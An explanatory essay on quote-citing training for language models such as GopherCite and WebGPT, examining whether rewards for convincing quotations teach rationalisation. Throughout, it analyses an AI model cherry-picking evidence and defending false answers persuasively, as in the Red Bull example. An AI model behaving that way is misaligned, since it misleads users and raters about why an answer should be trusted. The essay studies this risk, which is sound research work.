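# Does training a model to quote its sources teach it to rationalise? Evidence chosen after the answer, and how to test it

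## How a model is trained to answer with a quotation

Quote-citing training teaches a language model to answer a question and support its answer with a word-for-word passage from a source. People, or in later systems a second model, rate the answer and passage together, and training makes highly rated pairs more likely. The quotation lets a reader check the answer in seconds instead of trusting it or searching for evidence. The worry is that the model settles on its answer first and then learns which passage people will find convincing, so that the quotation persuades readers without justifying the answer. Whether this happens, and whether it matters, depends largely on how the training works.

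The dispute began with GopherCite, a system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it from an existing language model, Gopher. Language models predict and generate text (DeepMind, 2021). Given the text so far, Gopher assigns a probability to each of 32,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. It has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model.

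Nothing in that procedure separates true sentences from merely fluent ones. DeepMind's public announcement of *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of a question about how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but the 1936 date was made up. GopherCite answered "two" and showed a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980.

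Geoffrey Irving, who helped to supervise the project, explained the motive in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. Training a model to be accurate requires people to judge whether its answers are accurate, and Irving thought it "stupid" to show somebody a bare answer about how long George Washington lived and ask whether it was right. The judge also needs trustworthy information, which GopherCite makes the model itself find. Irving also had a longer-term plan in which models would argue in front of a human judge, with quotations supplying the checkable facts on which the arguments rested.

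### From question to quotation

GopherCite begins with retrieval, which means fetching relevant text from outside the model when a user asks a question. It sends the question to Google Search and takes up to ten of the top results, without checking whether the pages are reliable. WebGPT, a similar system that OpenAI built at about the same time, learned to write its own queries and gather snippets over several rounds.

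Web pages are often too long for the model, so a program shortens each one to the text around the snippet that Google returned. The system then attempts the same question many times, rotating through the pages and giving the model as much as possible of a single page each time. Competing candidate answers are therefore often based on different sources.

In each attempt the model writes a claim, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document as one continuous string. Fixed punctuation marks show where each part begins and ends. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the model wrote the claim "A Great Dane dog", the title of the Wikipedia article, and a sentence from the article that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

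Without constraints, a language model can misquote its sources. Menick and colleagues addressed this with constrained sampling, which adjusts the next-token probabilities before the model draws from them. A small program tracks whether the model is writing the claim, the title or the quotation. It allows any token in the claim. In the title, it blocks every token that would not reproduce the title of one of the documents in view. In the quotation, it blocks every token that does not occur at the right place in those documents, so the model can only continue copying, start copying from somewhere else, or stop. The quoted words therefore exist in the source, but the program does not affect whether they are relevant to the claim.

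Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of a whole response splits into two factors:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

Here c stands for the documents in view, and the vertical bar means "given". The model first produces an answer given the question and the documents, then a quotation given the question, the documents and that answer. Suppose that, with the Lake Placid page in view, the model writes "two" 80% of the time and then quotes the sentence with both dates half of those times. The probability of that answer and quotation together is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

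The equation is the ordinary chain rule of probability, and one could also factor the same quantity with the quotation first. GopherCite, however, actually writes the answer before the quotation. Menick and colleagues saw advantages in this order because they could score an answer without considering its evidence, and could give the model a ready-made claim and have it continue with a quotation. The second use shows how separable the two steps are, since the claim need not come from the model.

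Still, c appears in both factors. The model has the page before it writes the first word of its answer, so the answer may well come from the sentence it goes on to quote. It may also come from parametric memory, meaning what the model retains from its original training. Writing the answer before the quotation is compatible with either source.

### The first examples and the raters

Gopher had not been trained on this format, and no good enough dataset existed to teach it. Menick and colleagues started by prompting Gopher with a few worked examples followed by a question, so that it would continue the pattern. They generated tens of thousands of candidate responses this way and paid contractors to pick out the good ones, which gave them a starting set of about 5,000.

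For questions that call for an explanation, the prompt worked badly for getting an answer and a quotation together. The researchers instead had Gopher write the answer alone, then used a text-matching program to find the passage on the page closest to it in wording. The earliest quotations for these questions were therefore chosen after the answer, only for their similar wording, by a program that had no part in writing the answer. Raters filtered the results, and later rounds drew on samples from newly trained models, so this is only weak evidence of how the finished system arrives at an answer.

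The team used these examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on samples of the desired output to make it more likely to produce such output. They used only responses that raters had judged both plausible and supported, and kept the training short, at 60 steps covering 5,151 question-answer pairs. They aimed to teach the format while preserving Gopher's general abilities and the variety of its answers. After this training, the model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time on unfamiliar questions, even without constrained sampling.

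Raters saw a screen with one question and two candidate responses, each with its answer in one box and its quotation in another. They made three judgements.

- *Plausible*: the answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply, of the kind one might give in conversation.
- *Supported*: the quotation is "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". A rater who needed any further information, or who happened to know that the answer was false, was to withhold this mark.
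- *Preferred*: which of the two responses is better overall. A response with both marks beats one without them. Otherwise raters could favour helpfulness, natural English and brevity, including shorter evidence.

An answer can earn one of the first two marks, plausible and supported, without the other. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that sentence. Raters marked this answer supported but not plausible, since it repeats the question. Asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a precise day in 1977 and quoted a verse with no date in it. Raters marked that answer plausible but not supported.

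The instructions warned raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might even be deliberate lies, but told them to treat the evidence as a genuine quotation from Wikipedia and to assume that Wikipedia is always right. Raters were not allowed to search the web, and the screen didn't show the page's address, so they judged the quotation with only the title as a hint of its context. This kept the task quick and based the verdict on the passage the model selected.

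Menick and colleagues screened their raters by having 100 people judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. They kept the 24 who met the 85% threshold for agreement with the researchers. Further rounds of screening brought the pool to 113 raters.

### Turning ratings into a reward

People are too slow and expensive to score every response a model produces in training. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human preferences, in which a second model, called the reward model, learns to imitate the raters, and its scores replace theirs.

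GopherCite's reward model began as a smaller member of the Gopher family, with 7 billion parameters and one extra layer that outputs a single number. It learned from 33,242 pairs of responses. In the standard form of the method, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored response about 88%. Training adjusted the scores to make these probabilities fit the raters' choices. When raters declared a tie, the target was 50%. The model also learned to predict whether raters would mark a response as both supported and plausible, and the two tasks had equal weight in training.

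Menick and colleagues built 5,817 of the 33,242 pairs automatically, instead of taking them from raters' comparisons of GopherCite's answers. They used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which people have labelled claims as supported or refuted by passages from Wikipedia. Some of these pairs set a "yes" against a "no" with the same quotation attached. Others set a claim with its proper evidence against the same claim with random sentences. The researchers wanted to make the reward model better at checking whether a passage supports a claim. When they rated 50 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

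The reward model receives the question, the answer and the chosen quotation, but not the rest of the document, because Menick and colleagues wanted its input to match what a human user would see. A sentence two lines further down the page that contradicts what the quotation appears to say therefore cannot lower the score.

The researchers used that score in three ways.

The simplest method is to generate many responses, score each and show the user the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model that writes the responses. The system generated 64 responses for short factual questions, and for explanatory questions it got the best results with 16.

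Reinforcement learning does change it. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training shifts the writing model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The score applies to the whole string, so a response can gain from a better answer, from a better-chosen passage, or from both, and the number itself does not reveal which. A model that chases a score in this way tends to collapse into repeating whatever scores best. To hold it back, the team added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The quantity to minimise was

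loss = α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss)

with α set at 0.1 after a trial of that value against 0.05. A smaller α buys more reward at the cost of less varied answers. The model also lost points for faulty form, such as an empty claim, a wrong title or a misquotation, because the constrained sampling was still a prototype and let some errors through. This stage ran for 520 steps and used four explanatory questions for every short factual one.

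The third use is abstention. If even the best candidate scores below a fixed threshold, the system replaces it with "I don't know". The model always tries to answer, so the operator controls how often the system declines by setting the threshold. The reward model's score separated good answers from bad ones more reliably than the probability the model assigned to its own response.

Menick and colleagues repeated this process in rounds. They used the improved models to produce new responses, had raters judge them, and trained the next models on those judgements. They completed four rounds for short-answer questions and two more for explanatory ones.

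### Results

The team tested GopherCite on questions from two public collections. Natural Questions consists of factual queries that people typed into Google. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. After filtering and leaving out questions for which some system lacked a rating, 115 questions remained from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. Several raters judged each response, and the majority decided. The figures are the percentage of responses that earned both marks, with 90% confidence intervals.

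| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and paragraph chosen by human annotators | 83.5 ± 5.7 | – |
| FiD-DPR, a leading question-answering system of the time | 58.3 ± 7.6 | – |
| Prompted Gopher, with evidence found by text matching | – | 42.1 ± 7.4 |
| Supervised model, single sample | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| After reinforcement learning, single sample | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
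| Supervised model, best of 64 | **80.0 ± 6.1** | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 ± 6.7 | **66.9 ± 7.0** |

The headline scores, 80% on Natural Questions and 67% on ELI5, come from different setups. The best system on Natural Questions used no reinforcement learning and owed its gain to choosing among 64 attempts, while the best system on ELI5 combined both methods. With so few questions the margins of error are wide, so the difference between 80.0 and 74.8 may not be real. Menick and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which leaves less to gain from sampling many, and that the large share of ELI5 questions had pulled the model away from short factual answers. The reward model fairly clearly accounted for most of the gain in both cases. On Natural Questions it raised the supervised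 model's score by about 30 points without any change to that model.

On ELI5, the share of answers that raters found plausible as replies to the question fell slightly when the model trained with reinforcement learning generated more candidates for the reward model to choose from. This happened even though the reward model's score included a prediction of plausibility.

For some of the cruder baselines, the researchers used the correct answers that human annotators had recorded for the Natural Questions items and varied only the evidence. The share of answer-and-evidence pairs that earned both marks was 3.5% with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, 51.3% with the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, and 83.5% with the annotators' own paragraph. So a system trained on these ratings can gain a lot by choosing its passage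 well, beyond what it gains by getting the answer right.

When the system declined to answer roughly the third of questions it was least certain about, the share of its remaining answers that earned both marks rose further, to about 90% on Natural Questions and about 80% on ELI5. The first figure is above the human baseline, but the human answers covered every question, including the hard ones. On Natural Questions, raters preferred GopherCite's response to the annotators' response in 49.5% of direct comparisons. On ELI5, they preferred it to the top-rated Reddit answer in 42.9%.

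The 80% has two limitations. The raters for the Natural Questions test came from the same pool whose preferences had trained the reward model, so the test partly measures how well the system learned the tastes of those 113 people. (For ELI5 the team brought in new raters.) Answers can also be rated "supported and plausible" without being true, and the two measures differ sharply on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. When Filan asked how many of the well-rated answers were correct, Irving thought that false ones were quite infrequent but did not believe that the team had a good estimate.

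Today's search assistants and research agents still give answers with supporting sources, but much of how they work has changed. Rijo's *Explaining AI Mode* (2026) describes how Google's AI Mode splits a question into many searches and writes one response with supporting links. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presents an agent that learned to browse through reinforcement learning, browses for minutes at a time, and cites specific sentences or passages. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature in which the model only points to a place in a document and ordinary software copies out the words, which serves the same purpose as GopherCite's constrained sampling. The raters have also changed. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), judge models grade a research agent that is instructed to cite every non-trivial factual claim.

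## The argument that this training rewards rationalisation

In their July 2022 interview, Filan told Irving that GopherCite seemed to be trained to "confabulate convincing-sounding evidence". The model samples an answer, then samples whatever evidence sounds best for it. Irving replied that one quotation was never supposed to be enough. Filan also pointed out that the GopherCite paper raises the problem itself. Its introduction says that training encourages the answer to agree with the evidence, but that the method "makes no attempt to guarantee" that the evidence describes why the model gave that answer.

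A few months before the GopherCite paper, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) gave a similar warning about their own system in *WebGPT*. They wrote that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick, meaning to quote real text that favours an answer and leave out text that counts against it. The procedure rewards references that raters find convincing, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly. The researchers reported early signs of cherry-picking and expected it to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions.

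The early evidence that the reward taught WebGPT to cherry-pick is weak. Nakano and colleagues pointed to WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. In an example they picked to show a failure, WebGPT was asked whether somebody who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, and it answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought. But WebGPT could have acquired that tendency in other ways, for instance from GPT-3, the language model it was built on. The versions that Nakano and colleagues evaluated most closely also had not gone through reinforcement learning. Those versions had learned by imitating people who browsed the web, and a reward model then picked the best of up to 64 answers. The case that the reward creates an incentive to cherry-pick is much stronger, because one can derive that incentive from the reward.

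### What a real quotation can misrepresent

Confabulating means making something up. GopherCite's constrained sampling largely prevents the model from making up quotations, but the relation that the layout implies between the quotation and the answer may be false.

A reader who sees a quotation under a claim will probably assume that the quotation supports the claim, and can check by reading both. The reader may also assume that the model based its answer on the passage. Suppose the model had learned in training that Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics twice, answered "two" from memory, and then found a sentence with both dates. The quotation is accurate and supports the answer, but it played no part in producing that answer. The rater cannot tell from the screen whether the model read the sentence before or after answering.

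Another assumption is that the passage is a fair sample of what the sources contain. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study, which could seem convincing to somebody who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate the result. That reader would come away too confident even if everything in the answer were true.

These last two failures can occur separately. A model could base its answer on an unrepresentative passage and quote that passage, in which case the quotation is the real source of a badly founded answer. It could also answer from memory and then quote a passage that happens to represent the literature well. Filan's worry combines the two failures. If the answer comes first and the reward is for persuasion, the procedure doesn't require the passage to be either the source of the answer or a fair sample of the evidence.

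### Two pressures in one reward

Reinforcement learning in GopherCite maximises the expected reward, the average score that the model's responses would earn. Take a single question with its documents already in view. Let P(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, P(q | a) the probability that it then quotes passage q, and R(a, q) the reward model's score for the pair. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the expected reward is

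J = Σₐ P(a) × V(a), where V(a) = Σ_q P(q | a) × R(a, q)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the possibilities". V(a) is the average score that answer a earns, given how the model currently chooses its quotations. Training adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient and write ∇J. Both P(a) and P(q | a) depend on the parameters, so the product rule of calculus splits the gradient into two parts:

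∇J = Σₐ P(a) × Σ_q R(a, q) × ∇P(q | a) + Σₐ V(a) × ∇P(a)

The part before the plus sign can be called the quotation term, and the part after it the answer term.

The quotation term holds the answer fixed and moves probability towards the passages that score best for it. In the simplest version, the model has a separate adjustable number for each passage and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The push on a passage is then P(a) × P(q | a) × [R(a, q) − V(a)]. A passage gains probability if it scores above the average passage for the same answer, regardless of how other answers score. Filan's remark is therefore exactly right about the quotation term, because when the model has sampled a false answer, this part of training still teaches it to defend that answer better.

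The answer term moves probability towards answers that the model can already support convincingly. In the same simple version, the push on an answer is P(a) × [V(a) − J], so an answer gains probability if its average score, V(a), is above the average over all answers, J. While writing a response, the model cannot go back and change its answer if it finds no good quotation. But over many rounds of training, it can come to give answers without good quotations less often, because they keep earning low scores.

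Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers the Lake Placid question with "two" 80% of the time and "three", which is false, 20% of the time. For each answer it chooses evenly between two passages, which score 0.9 and 0.5 in support of "two", and 0.6 and 0.1 in support of "three". V is therefore 0.70 for "two" and 0.35 for "three". The quotation term makes the model more likely to choose the 0.6 passage when it has said "three", but the answer term makes it less likely to say "three". If the model learns to choose the best passage every time, V rises to 0.9 for "two" and 0.6 for "three", so the answer term still favours the true answer.

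Now change the 0.6 to 0.95, as if the page contained a very quotable but misleading sentence. V for "three" starts at 0.525, which is below 0.70, so at first training favours the truth. Once the model has learned to pick the best passage for each answer, the comparison is between 0.95 and 0.9, and training favours "three". Getting better at quoting has reversed the pressure on the answer. (In practice the outcome would also depend on how rare "three" had become by then, and on the drift penalty.)

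The effect of this training therefore depends on whether the best available passage for a true answer is more convincing than the best available passage for a false one. If it is, the answer term makes the model more accurate, and the quotation term mainly helps it to present true answers well. If it isn't, the answer term teaches the model to give the false answer, and the quotation term teaches it to support that answer as persuasively as possible.

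TruthfulQA, which asks about popular falsehoods, contains clear examples of the bad case. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer both plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer is hard to support here, because search is unlikely to find a page stating that Red Bull cannot make wings grow. Across the whole set, with the best of 16 candidates chosen for each question, raters judged 59.3% of the supervised model's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. That model had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the figures show what the ratings would reward, not the effect of training on them. TruthfulQA is also an unusually adversarial test, since the web usually has more and better text supporting the right answer to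 an ordinary factual query.

The reward does not depend on how the model arrived at its answer. A model that reads "two" off the page and a model that recalls "two" from its training earn the same score if they show the same passage. Training may still indirectly favour reading, since an answer taken from the page comes with a passage to quote, and an answer from memory may not. But the habit a model picks up would depend on whether reading or recalling is easier to learn.

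The problem can also arise when a model gathers its evidence before writing the answer. WebGPT, the subject of Nakano and colleagues' warning, works this way. It collects references while browsing, then composes an answer from the question and the collected passages once browsing ends. For such a system, the equation factors the other way round, into P(references) × P(answer | references). The second term favours the most convincing answer for whatever references the model has gathered, and the first favours references that lead to convincing answers. A model could still collect passages with a likely answer in mind and skip those that complicate it.

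### What one selected passage is worth

Suppose a passage drawn at random from the search results has a 50% chance of seeming to support an answer if the answer is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. Suppose also that, before seeing any evidence, the reader gives the answer a 50% chance of being true. These figures are invented, but the method applies to any others.

A random passage is five times as likely to support the answer if the answer is true (probability 0.5) as if it is false (0.1), so the likelihood ratio for a supporting passage is 5. If the reader sees one random passage and it supports the answer, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 5 to 1, and the probability that the answer is true rises to 5/6, or about 83%.

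If the model instead searches 16 passages and shows the best one, the reader sees a supporting passage whenever at least one of the 16 supports the answer. If the passages are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.5¹⁶ for a true answer, which is practically 1, and 1 − 0.9¹⁶ for a false one, which is about 0.81. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.23 and the probability that the answer is true falls to 55%, even if the reader sees the same passage that justified 83% before.

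| Passages searched | True answer finds support | False answer finds support | Likelihood ratio | Probability of truth | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5.00 | 83% | 40 points |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 3.95 | 80% | 56 points |
| 4 | 94% | 34% | 2.73 | 73% | 59 points |
| 8 | 99.6% | 57% | 1.75 | 64% | 43 points |
| 16 | 100% | 81% | 1.23 | 55% | 19 points |
| 64 | 100% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.1 points |

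Suppose a response earns 1 when its passage seems to support the answer and 0 otherwise. The gap in the last column is then how much more a true answer earns on average than a false one, once the model has learned to find the best passage. This gap is the signal available to the answer term of the gradient. It grows at first, peaking at about 60 points with three passages, because a single random passage often fails to support a true answer and a little searching finds one that does. Beyond three passages, nearly every true answer already has a supporting passage, so further searching mostly helps the false ones.

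The full search results still contain the information that the quotation leaves out. If the model searches 16 passages and finds no support, the odds are about 12,000 to 1 against the answer, which is a good reason for a system to decline to answer when its best candidate scores badly. The number of supporting passages is also very informative. The odds are about 3,500 to 1 in favour of the answer if 8 of the 16 support it, but about 150 to 1 against if only 2 do. A reader who sees only the best passage cannot tell these two cases apart.

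In GopherCite's best-of-16 and best-of-64 procedures, unlike in this example, the candidates include different answers as well as different quotations. The number of passages the model effectively searches could be smaller than the number of candidates, because several may draw on the same page, or larger, because the model chooses among all the sentences on a page each time it picks a quotation.

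#### When the passages are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption, because web pages copy from one another. If all 16 passages repeat a single source, searching them adds nothing and the ratio stays at 5.

Partial copying can raise or lower the ratio. If one false answer in ten is a popular myth that every page repeats, and the other nine have no support anywhere, a search finds support for 10% of false answers however long it runs. It almost always finds support for a true answer with independent passages. The ratio after 16 passages is then 10, higher than for a single random passage. In the opposite case, half of the true answers have support on every page and half on none, while false answers have scattered, independent support. The ratio is then 0.5 / 0.81, or about 0.61, and finding a supporting passage lowers the probability that the answer is true from 50% to 38%.

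The effect of searching also depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose a randomly drawn passage has a 0.1 probability of explicitly supporting the answer if the answer is true, and 0.001 if it is false. Finding such a passage in a single draw gives a likelihood ratio of 100. If the model instead picks it as the best of 16 independent passages, the ratio is still about 51, enough to raise a 50% prior to 98%. Searching does the most damage to middling evidence, which the model can also find for a false answer if it looks for long enough.

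*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether the highest values picked from a larger sample are more or less informative to a decision maker than the same amount of random data. This depends on the shape of the distribution the data come from, and the paper identifies conditions under which selection always helps and others under which it always harms. The fall from 83% to 55% therefore reflects one set of assumptions. More generally, a reader cannot work out the value of a selected passage from its words alone.

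### Older arguments about selected evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, made this point with a parable in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and various signs, such as a blue stamp, hint at which. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with the signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. Nothing the arguer adds above the bottom line can make it more likely to be correct. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first and then writes down a probability, so different signs would have led to a different bottom line.

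A model that writes its answer and then looks for a quotation works in the same order as the clever arguer, but differs in two ways. First, GopherCite has the documents in view before it writes its answer, whereas the arguer's conclusion depends only on the bids. Second, training changes which answers the model writes. An arguer in the same position would earn a fee for persuading buyers and could choose which box to argue for. He would choose the box with the better-looking case, which will often be the one with the diamond. The parable captures the quotation term well but has no counterpart to the answer term.

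The evidence an arguer selects can still inform somebody else, but what it supports depends on how the arguer selected it. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) shows this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips whatever happened, each head doubles the odds of a heads-biased coin, bringing them to 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and only heads, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, which makes the odds 16 to 1 in favour of a tails-biased coin.

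Yudkowsky rightly warns against ignoring an argument just because its author selected the evidence, since that would let people dismiss whatever they dislike. Someone who already knows a subject well has no reason to imagine more hidden facts on the other side and has to address the ones presented. The danger of being misled is greatest for someone who is new to the subject and hears only one side, which is the usual position of people who ask a search assistant a question.

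### When a reader can discount for selection

In economics, the standard reply to worries about selected evidence is that a sceptical audience can undo the selection. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a "persuasion game" in which a salesman has N pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them from a buyer but cannot misreport them. Truth-in-advertising laws might impose such a rule, and constrained sampling similarly prevents GopherCite from misquoting its sources.

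Suppose first that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when each side responds sensibly to the other, the salesman conceals nothing relevant. The buyer assumes the worst about any missing item, so a salesman whose data are even slightly better than the worst case gains by showing them.

A second version, in which the buyer can take in only k of the N items, is closer to the case of a single quotation. Milgrom showed that in one equilibrium the salesman always reports the k most favourable items. The buyer knows this and isn't fooled, because he assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. In the example of the 16 passages, k is 1 and N is 16, and a reader who knows the rule and both probabilities arrives at 55% instead of 83%. This discount corrects the reader's belief but doesn't recover the information in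 the other 15 passages.

All this requires the buyer to know how much data the salesman has. Milgrom mentioned the case in which N is uncertain and the buyer cannot verify it, but did not explore it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a related difficulty in which a seller's product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad results can stay silent and pass for one with inconclusive results, so the buyer rates a bad product somewhat too highly. A missing counter-quotation is ambiguous in the same way, because the sources may contain no counter-evidence or the model may have passed over it.

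To judge how much to discount a quote as evidence, a rater needs some idea of how many passages the model searched, how it chose among them, and how often support can be found for a false answer to that kind of question. The instructions gave GopherCite's raters a reason to be suspicious in general, but the raters could not see the pool of passages, so they could not estimate how much to discount.

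People also discount selectively presented evidence too little, even when they could do better. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory version of the disclosure game. As expected, senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback. In a related experiment, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants acting as researchers selected their samples strategically, much as theory predicts, but those evaluating the results departed significantly from the theory. Neither experiment involved language models, but both concern the kind of inference that a rater of quotations would have to make.

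Judge models may be no better at allowing for evidence they haven't been shown. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines cases in which such judges gave a one-sided verdict on a claim with material evidence on both sides. In one condition, the judge had to list the evidence for and against the claim before ruling. On most of these claims, it listed the counter-evidence and still gave a one-sided verdict in the same exchange. A judge that gives too little weight to evidence it has just listed seems unlikely to allow for evidence it never saw.

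One remedy is to show raters more of the search results. Filan suggested to Irving that raters would give more informative ratings if they read all the Google results, though this would take much longer and leave more room for error. Irving thought better procedures could also improve the ratings without taking more of the raters' time. For example, a model could point out the one consideration a rater had missed.

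Even if raters discounted hand-picked quotations by exactly the right amount, the incentive to rationalise would remain. GopherCite's reward model learns from comparisons, so only the gap between two scores matters. If a rater marks both responses down equally because each shows a hand-picked quotation, the gap doesn't change and the response with the more convincing quotation is still preferred. The discount doesn't help with the *supported* mark either, because a rater who concludes that a lone quotation justifies only 55% confidence should withhold the mark from true and false answers alike. The discount changes what the model learns only if it differs between responses, and the rater can't vary it appropriately without knowing something about the passages the model left out.

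## The argument that a quotation only has to be checkable

Someone could accept that this training gives a model an incentive to rationalise and still argue that this doesn't matter, because a quotation is there to let the reader check the answer. It can do that even if it played no part in producing the answer. If a passage says that Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics in 1932 and 1980, the reader has good reason to believe that it hosted them twice. A model that already had the answer and then found the passage has done the same as a historian who remembers a date and looks up a reference before publishing it.

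There is also a practical argument for the view. In the interview with Filan, Irving imagined a model that reads 100 terabytes of data and draws its answer from all of it. No person could follow the full reasons for such an answer, so the model has to show a small part that lets a person check it. Irving described this as the part "most relevant for whether the human will agree", which is close to what Filan was worried about. Unless the person judges well, the passage that best wins their agreement is not the one that best shows whether the answer is right.

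### Irving's replies

Irving replied to Filan that GopherCite reads a document before it answers and quotes, so an observer knows which document the model had read. He said interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would show where the information actually came from. DeepMind had not applied such methods to GopherCite, and Irving called the field "nascent".

Knowing the document doesn't tell us whether the model took its answer from the page or from memory. Even if the answer came from memory, the quotation helps to explain why the user sees it, because the reward model picks the candidate whose answer and quotation together score highest. If the winning candidate had carried an irrelevant quotation, the system would probably have shown a different candidate, perhaps with a different answer. But the quotation affects this choice by looking convincing to a model of human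 raters, so its role in the selection doesn't resolve Filan's worry.

Irving next argued that choosing a quotation that may not be the real reason for an answer is "not fundamentally different" from ordinary text generation. When a language model writes "two, because the town hosted the Games in 1932 and 1980", the words after "because" may not describe what caused it to write "two". This is true, but a widespread problem can still be harmful. A reader can compare a quotation with its source, which is an advantage over a reason in the model's own words. But quotations also invite more trust, and Menick and colleagues themselves wrote that they give users "a qualitatively different level of trust" compared with unsupported answers.

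Irving's last point was that one quotation was never meant to be enough. The project isolated the skill of producing one, and the plan was to move on to several quotations and to models that respond to each other with different ones. Irving expected the eventual solution to include both this and interpretability. This is the most persuasive reply, but it defends a larger system that did not yet exist. It also relies on an assumption that Irving had explained earlier in the interview. Some researchers ask whether models will explain themselves honestly at all, while Irving mostly assumed that they roughly would and worked on getting as much as possible out of their explanations. Filan's question was whether the training itself undermines that assumption.

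Irving, now chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has since pursued the adversarial part of the plan. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, discusses using a second AI system to point out flaws in the first one's outputs. A summary of the paper lists "good human input" among the things debate needs in order to reward the right behaviour.

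### How a claim arises and what justifies it

Philosophers of science have long distinguished the origin of a claim from its justification. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) named these the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". Real thinking is vague and skips steps, so Reichenbach held that the theory of knowledge should study "a logical substitute rather than real processes". His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he publishes its proof. The published proof is not faulty just because nobody thought that way.

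Suppose somebody notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and guesses that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The guess might come from a pattern of floor tiles or from a dream. The proof comes later. The rule holds for n = 1, and if it holds for n, adding the next odd number gives

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

so it also holds for n + 1, and therefore for every whole number after 1. A reader who follows these steps has all the justification there is, and the origin of the guess makes no difference. Nor can the mathematician have left out some inconvenient fact that would overturn the result, because no further information can make a valid proof invalid.

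Reichenbach's distinction is a slightly weaker defence of a quotation than this example suggests. He required the substitute to correspond to the actual thinking closely enough that the thinker would accept it as what he had meant. A passage unrelated to how the model reached its answer would not qualify.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the broader idea that a claim's merit does not depend on its origin became widely accepted in the 19th century, as more philosophers came to think that scientists establish a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with what they observe. Newton had wanted to derive propositions from the phenomena, while his contemporary Christiaan Huygens was willing to start from a hypothesis and test what followed from it. Writing the answer first is acceptable by Huygens's standard, but the hypothesis has to be able to fail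 the test. A scientist who makes twenty predictions and reports only the three that came true has not tested much, and a model that picks a passage because it agrees with the answer is doing something similar.

### Whose belief needs the reason

Somebody can have good grounds for a belief and yet hold it because of something else. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it the basing relation. On the usual view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls a belief merely "justifiable" if the person has sufficient reasons for it but has not connected them to it. Such a belief may still be true, since holding a belief for bad reasons does not make it false, as Bondy and Carter point out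 in *Well-Founded Belief*.

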